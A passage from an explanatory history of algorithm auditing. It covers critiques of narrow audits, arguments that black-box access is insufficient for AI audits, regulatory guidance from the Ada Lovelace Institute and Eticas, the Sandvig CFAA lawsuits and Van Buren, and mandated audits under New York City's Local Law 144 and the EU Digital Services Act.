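Vecchione and colleagues recognised that there are good reasons to keep some audits narrow. A fake candidate at an interview, unlike a fake résumé, might take a real applicant's place. The criticism that auditors exclude the people affected applies less to the 2014 paper than to much of the later work, because the paper favoured collaborative audits with volunteers. Eslami and her colleagues later studied audits in which users chose what to test.

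In *Making Algorithms Public*, Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024) raised the broader question of who decides what an audit covers and what counts as passing. A statistician can test whether a coin lands heads half the time, but not whether a coin toss is a fair way to make a decision. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired an auditor that found no bias, but it had not let the auditor examine the software's most controversial features, including facial analysis.

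Independent auditors face the problem too. After *Gender Shades*, Microsoft and IBM accepted the results and promised to improve their software. Two years later, a follow-up audit found no significant differences in accuracy by gender or skin colour in the systems tested earlier. But critics of police surveillance argued that the police used face recognition disproportionately in minority neighbourhoods, where more accurate software could support even more policing.

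Yet *Gender Shades* also shows the value of a narrow, checkable result. None of the companies disputed it, and it brought attention to Buolamwini and Gebru's wider objections, including through Buolamwini's testimony to Congress. Geiger and colleagues accept statistical audits, but want auditors to treat the result as a starting point for public debate about whether and how an institution should use the system.

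In *The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), Abeba Birhane, Briana Vecchione and colleagues observed that audits had spread from universities to regulators, law firms, journalists and consultancies, but that only some led to accountability. Head and Metaxa teach this criticism alongside a more hopeful example. In a follow-up to *Gender Shades*, companies that the researchers had contacted improved their software, while those they had not contacted did not. Publicity can work, but it depends on whether the company is willing to respond. In the SABRE case, rival airlines had collected evidence of the bias, but it still took a regulator to ban the practice.

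### Is outside access enough?

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued against relying only on outside access in a 2024 FAccT paper, *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor who can only send prompts to an AI model and read the replies can try just a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The auditor may therefore miss rare failures, and may not be able to tell from the replies what caused the failures they find.

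Casper and colleagues argued that auditors should also be able to examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and information about how the developer had built and tested it. With the weights, auditors could search for failures more efficiently, study the model's internal activity and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. This is a serious objection to the 2021 definition, which limits audits to evidence from outside.

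How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Metaxa's team needed only the chatbots' answers to learn what they tell people about abortion law, but answers alone would be much weaker evidence that a model has no dangerous hidden ability. Outsiders can also start work without a company's permission, while HireVue's audit shows how a company can limit what an auditor sees by controlling access. According to Penn Engineering, Metaxa hopes that regulators will eventually require companies to cooperate and hand over data.

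### A lasting community

The field's early promoters proposed a workshop at the University of Michigan, where Sandvig works, to "coordinate a new research community". The workshop would bring together specialists in subjects as different as law, machine learning, social inequality and game theory, who rarely met, and produce a report on the state of the field. Some of the problems listed in the proposal went beyond the 2014 paper, such as how to certify that a system is free of bias and how to audit a platform that may be deliberately hiding discrimination.

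By March 2026 Andrew Head and Metaxa required students in their University of Pennsylvania course to read the 2014 paper. They introduced its five designs as a foundation, then moved on to the broader goal from 2021 and everyday audits by users. Much of the lecture covered later developments, including audits of language models.

The following month MIT Press published *Auditing AI*, a short introduction for non-specialists. Karahalios, Sandvig and Eslami wrote it with eight others, including Vaccaro, Metaxa and J. Nathan Matias, who had written up the Harvard talk. The group met in Princeton in 2024, according to the book's author note.

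The book begins with past cases, as Cathy Davidson's review (2026) describes. One is a formula for deciding which patients receive kidney transplants first. Auditors found disparities by age, gender, geography and race, which forced a debate about who should get the chance to live longer. Four later chapters cover the steps of an audit, how to interpret the results, what to do afterwards and what a healthy system of auditing would need. The last two chapters address the problem that Birhane and colleagues had identified.

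The course and the book show that people still teach and develop the 2014 work, but much of this evidence comes from insiders. Metaxa co-wrote the 2021 survey and the book and teaches the course. The ESC Center, which commissioned the book according to *Auditing AI Book Released*, is at Sandvig's university. Even Geiger and colleagues, who criticised the field, thanked Sandvig, Karahalios and Vaccaro for conversations that informed their paper. The two literature reviews are more independent, since neither shares an author with the 2014 paper or the book.

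## Audits in policy guidance, court cases and law

The 2014 paper ended with proposals for changing the law. Governments could order platforms to publish their algorithms or punish platforms that discriminate. Sandvig and colleagues preferred "regulation toward auditability", meaning rules that would make platforms easier for outsiders to test.

Karahalios and her colleagues wanted an exception in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for audits in the public interest. They also wanted scholarly associations to accept that researchers may sometimes break a website's terms of service if the benefit outweighs the harm. Their most ambitious idea was an "algorithm observatory" with the money and staff to audit platforms routinely. It might be run by a government, researchers, users or campaigners.

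They based their argument on a comparison with the housing audits of the 1970s, which society tolerated even though they deceived landlords. The same test on a large website would barely burden the company, but the law might treat it as a crime. When discrimination moved online, it became harder to see and riskier to investigate.

### Advice for regulators

The 2014 paper's clearest influence on policy advice is in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021). The institute, a British research body, wrote the guide mainly for Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, which was due to gain powers over social media and search companies under the Online Safety Bill. The institute lists six ways to audit a platform and says the list is "derived from" the 2014 paper and Bandy's review.

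| 2014 design | Institute's method | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Code audit | A regulator could demand access and question the engineers |
| Noninvasive user audit | User survey | Relies on what users report, without automatic recording |
| Scraping audit | Scraping audit | A regulator would have explicit legal power to scrape |
| Part of the scraping audit | API audit | Becomes a method of its own |
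| Sock puppet audit | Sock-puppet audit | Platforms could help the regulator simulate particular users |
| Crowdsourced or collaborative audit | Crowd-sourced audit | Mostly records normal use instead of setting tasks |

An API lets one program request data from another. The 2014 paper mentioned that a scraping script could use APIs, and noted that each platform probably had its own. The institute pointed out that a regulator could order a company to build a new API, for example to show what the platform recommends to an anonymised sample of children.

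The institute agreed with Karahalios and her 2014 co-authors that a code audit was unlikely to find an explicit instruction to cause harm. It was more hopeful about code audits than they were, because a regulator can demand material that companies refuse to give researchers. Ofcom could start with a step-by-step description of the algorithm in plain English and check it against the code where necessary. In an Australian case against the hotel comparison site Trivago, computer scientists had reviewed the ranking algorithm and explained to the court which features counted most.

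The two designs that rely on real users changed more. The institute's main example of a crowdsourced audit is The Markup's Citizen Browser, which paid more than 2,000 people to let it record what Facebook and YouTube showed them. By the 2014 definitions this was a noninvasive user audit, because the participants had no set tasks. The institute repeated the 2014 judgment that crowdsourcing was the most promising design, although it now recommended a rather different method. Sandvig and colleagues had favoured human testers largely for legal reasons, and the institute acknowledged that those reasons matter less to a regulator with its own powers.

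The guide also had a different purpose from the 2014 paper, which was about discrimination. The institute was interested in illegal and harmful content, and it left out methods of testing for bias because the bill was unlikely to cover them.

The institute's recommendations resemble "regulation toward auditability". It wanted laws that would let regulators audit platforms whenever they saw fit, support audits by universities and civil society groups, and penalise companies that obstruct audits. But the institute cites the 2014 paper for the methods and their weaknesses, not for these recommendations, so the paper's influence on them is uncertain.

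The Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide*, for people who test a system without its owner's help, gives the 2014 paper less credit. It cites the paper as an earlier guide and borrows its diagram of a platform and its users. Four of its seven methods share names with the 2014 designs: code, scraping, sock puppet and crowdsourcing. Like the Ada Lovelace Institute, Eticas uses "crowdsourcing" to mean collecting data from people's ordinary use. Its separate "experimental user audit", in which people carry out set tasks, is the 2014 crowdsourced design under a new name.

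Eticas also thought that earlier guides concentrated too much on websites and apps. Some systems affect people who never use them. In Spain, for example, the authorities use a tool called VioGén to estimate the danger to a victim of gender-based violence and decide how to protect her. Eticas could not get the tool's original database, so it used public homicide records, and a partner organisation, the Ana Bella Foundation, interviewed women who had experienced such violence. The five designs of 2014 would have been little help here, since there was no platform to query.

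Both guides come from outside government. The best official record of the 2014 designs is a court case in which two of the paper's authors were plaintiffs.

### The lawsuit against the CFAA

In June 2016 Sandvig and Karahalios sued the US attorney general over the CFAA, with lawyers from the ACLU. The other plaintiffs were Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, computer scientists at Northeastern University, and the publisher of the news site *The Intercept*. The US District Court for the District of Columbia described the plaintiffs' plans in *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018).

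Sandvig and Karahalios were writing a program to create bots, each with several fake profiles. The bots would search for homes on real estate websites while behaving in ways associated with people of a particular race. The researchers could then scrape the listings shown to each profile and check whether this behaviour changed the results. They were combining sock puppets and scraping, the two designs they had called legally risky in their 2014 paper. The court took this account from the plaintiffs' complaint, so it shows the researchers using their own designs, but not that the court had found the 2014 paper independently.

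Mislove and Wilson planned to create fake employers and fake candidates on hiring websites and see how the sites ranked the candidates. To avoid wasting anyone's time, they would label the jobs as not real.

All of this would break the websites' terms of service. Many sites banned scraping or bots, and some required researchers to ask permission first. The US Department of Justice had treated such violations as crimes, and a first offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act usually carried up to a year in prison.

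The government replied that nobody was likely to prosecute harmless research. Under its charging policy, prosecution for violating terms of service alone "may not be warranted", and a senior official did not expect it. Judge John Bates wanted a firm promise not to prosecute, but the government never gave one.

In March 2018 Bates decided that the act restricts what information people can access, not what they do with it afterwards. Scraping a public page was therefore legal under the act, and so was using a bot, which he regarded as a tool for doing faster what its creator could do by hand. He rejected, for the plaintiffs' research, the distinction between programs and people that Sandvig and colleagues had found absurd.

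This meant the housing study was not a crime, and the judge dismissed Sandvig and Karahalios's claims. Only the fake accounts on hiring sites still seemed criminal to him, because an account gives access to information that other visitors can't see. Mislove and Wilson could continue to argue that punishing them for creating such accounts would violate their right to free speech.

In March 2020, Bates took a different view of the accounts. He ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that people gain unauthorised access only if they get past a barrier that checks who they are, such as a password. A researcher who opens an account under an invented name and logs in with its own password hasn't bypassed such a barrier. Breaking a consumer website's terms of service was therefore not a crime under the CFAA.

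The judge reasoned that terms of service are long, change often and give people little warning that they might be committing a crime. He added that treating violations as crimes would turn "each webmaster into his own legislature". Since the research was legal under the act, he dismissed the case without deciding the free speech question.

After the ruling, companies might still sue researchers under other laws. Bates also left open whether it would be a crime for a researcher to keep visiting a public website after its owner had sent a letter telling them to stop.

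### What the lawsuit changed

The ACLU of DC called the 2020 decision a victory but also "just one judge's opinion". No court order stopped the government from prosecuting the researchers, so they appealed. They put the appeal on hold because the Supreme Court had agreed to hear *Van Buren v. United States*, about a Georgia police officer who had searched an official database for a purpose unrelated to his work. The ACLU submitted a brief in that case on the need for civil rights testing online, and cited *Sandvig v. Barr* throughout.

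The Supreme Court ruled for the officer in June 2021, by six votes to three. It held that people who are allowed to obtain information from a computer do not break the act by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose (Congressional Research Service, *Van Buren v. United States*, 2021). The law professor Ronald Mann called the decision the court's "first serious look" at the act (*Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*). The researchers considered their victory confirmed and dropped the appeal.

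*Van Buren* did not completely settle the matter for websites. In a footnote, the Supreme Court left open whether only technical barriers can put information off limits, or whether a contract or policy can too. The EFF, a digital rights group, thought the rest of the opinion made it unlikely that a company could create a crime through clever wording of its terms. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the Ada Lovelace Institute went too far when it told regulators that the Court had ruled that violating a website's terms does not violate the act.

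The rulings support a more modest claim about Karahalios's lawsuit than the MIT Media Lab made when she returned to MIT. The lab announced that the lawsuit was "widely considered" to have "changed the definition of 'hacking' in the U.S." But a district court does not set the law for the whole country, and Bates was following three federal appeals courts that had already read the act narrowly. The national change came from *Van Buren*, a case to which Karahalios was not a party. By 2020 her claims were no longer part of the Sandvig case.

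In the suit, a federal judge considered the housing study that Karahalios and Sandvig had planned and said that scraping and using bots could be legal. The ACLU could cite the later ruling in the case as precedent before the Supreme Court. According to the ACLU of DC, the justices mentioned the case as an example.

Karahalios and her co-authors did not get the exception they had asked for in 2014. At one point the plaintiffs suggested that the act should not cover harmless violations of terms of service, but Bates found no basis for this in its wording. Instead, he narrowed the offence for everyone, so a company that scrapes public pages for profit benefits from his reasoning as much as a researcher looking for racial discrimination.

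### Audits that the law requires

New York City went further and made some audits compulsory. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers may not use certain automated tools to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often a tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

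This is a compliance audit, a check against a legal standard. Like the 2014 paper, it addresses discrimination. It also supplies what Sandvig and colleagues had found missing for algorithms, a standard like those financial auditors use to check a company's accounts. But the city's law relies on the cooperation of the employer or the tool's maker, which can choose and pay the auditor. In most of the 2014 designs, outsiders choose the target and collect the evidence themselves. The law would also do little about a job site that shows advertisements for well-paid work mostly to men, because it covers only people who have already applied.

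Metaxa's research group examined the law in the 2025 FAccT study by Gerchick and colleagues. Metaxa had written the 2021 survey with Karahalios and Sandvig, which connects research on this law to the people who developed algorithm audits. However, the study was done after the law took effect, so it is not evidence that the 2014 paper helped to shape the law.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year to check whether they are meeting their obligations under the act. Under separate rules, researchers who want to study certain risks to society can apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data. The company does not choose these researchers or their questions.

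The rule on data access is closer to what Sandvig and colleagues wanted, but access to data does not by itself give researchers permission to run experiments such as sock puppet audits.

The similarity doesn't show that EU lawmakers drew on the 2014 paper. They had more recent reasons to act. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed to misinformation about COVID-19 and to the Facebook Papers, leaked company documents that alarmed policymakers around the world in 2021.

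### A formal role for users

Sandvig and colleagues hoped ordinary users would help run audits. They imagined volunteer networks, with names such as AngryPatients and WaryCreditCardUsers, whose members would watch the algorithms that mattered to them.

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a more limited role for users than they have in user-driven auditing. They would supply evidence, and Ofcom would decide what to investigate. The regulator could survey users to find out where to look for problems, as it had done for COVID-19 misinformation in 2020. It could also recruit a panel of people and record what a platform showed them, or order the platform to run the panel and report the results, though Ofcom would then have to trust the company's figures.

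To give the people affected more influence, Eticas advises auditors to work with civil society groups on the scope, methods and aims of an audit, to put each side's duties in a contract and to pay the groups where possible. This advice does not give users a legal right to demand an investigation.

### Audits with a company's consent

Sandvig and colleagues expected "organized and powerful corporate opposition" to audits, especially from companies with something to hide. But they thought a "virtuous" company might agree to an audit to win the public's trust. They also thought Netflix might have welcomed *The Atlantic*'s investigation of its film categories as free publicity for a system it was proud of.

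The Eticas Foundation uses the term "internal audit" when independent auditors work with a system's developers, who supply the data. The auditors can examine how the developers designed and tested the system, which a sock puppet audit cannot reveal. This partly answers the objection by Casper and colleagues that outside access is not enough. But unless the law requires the audit, the company must consent, and Eticas warns that companies are not always willing. A company that agrees may still restrict what the auditor examines, as HireVue did.
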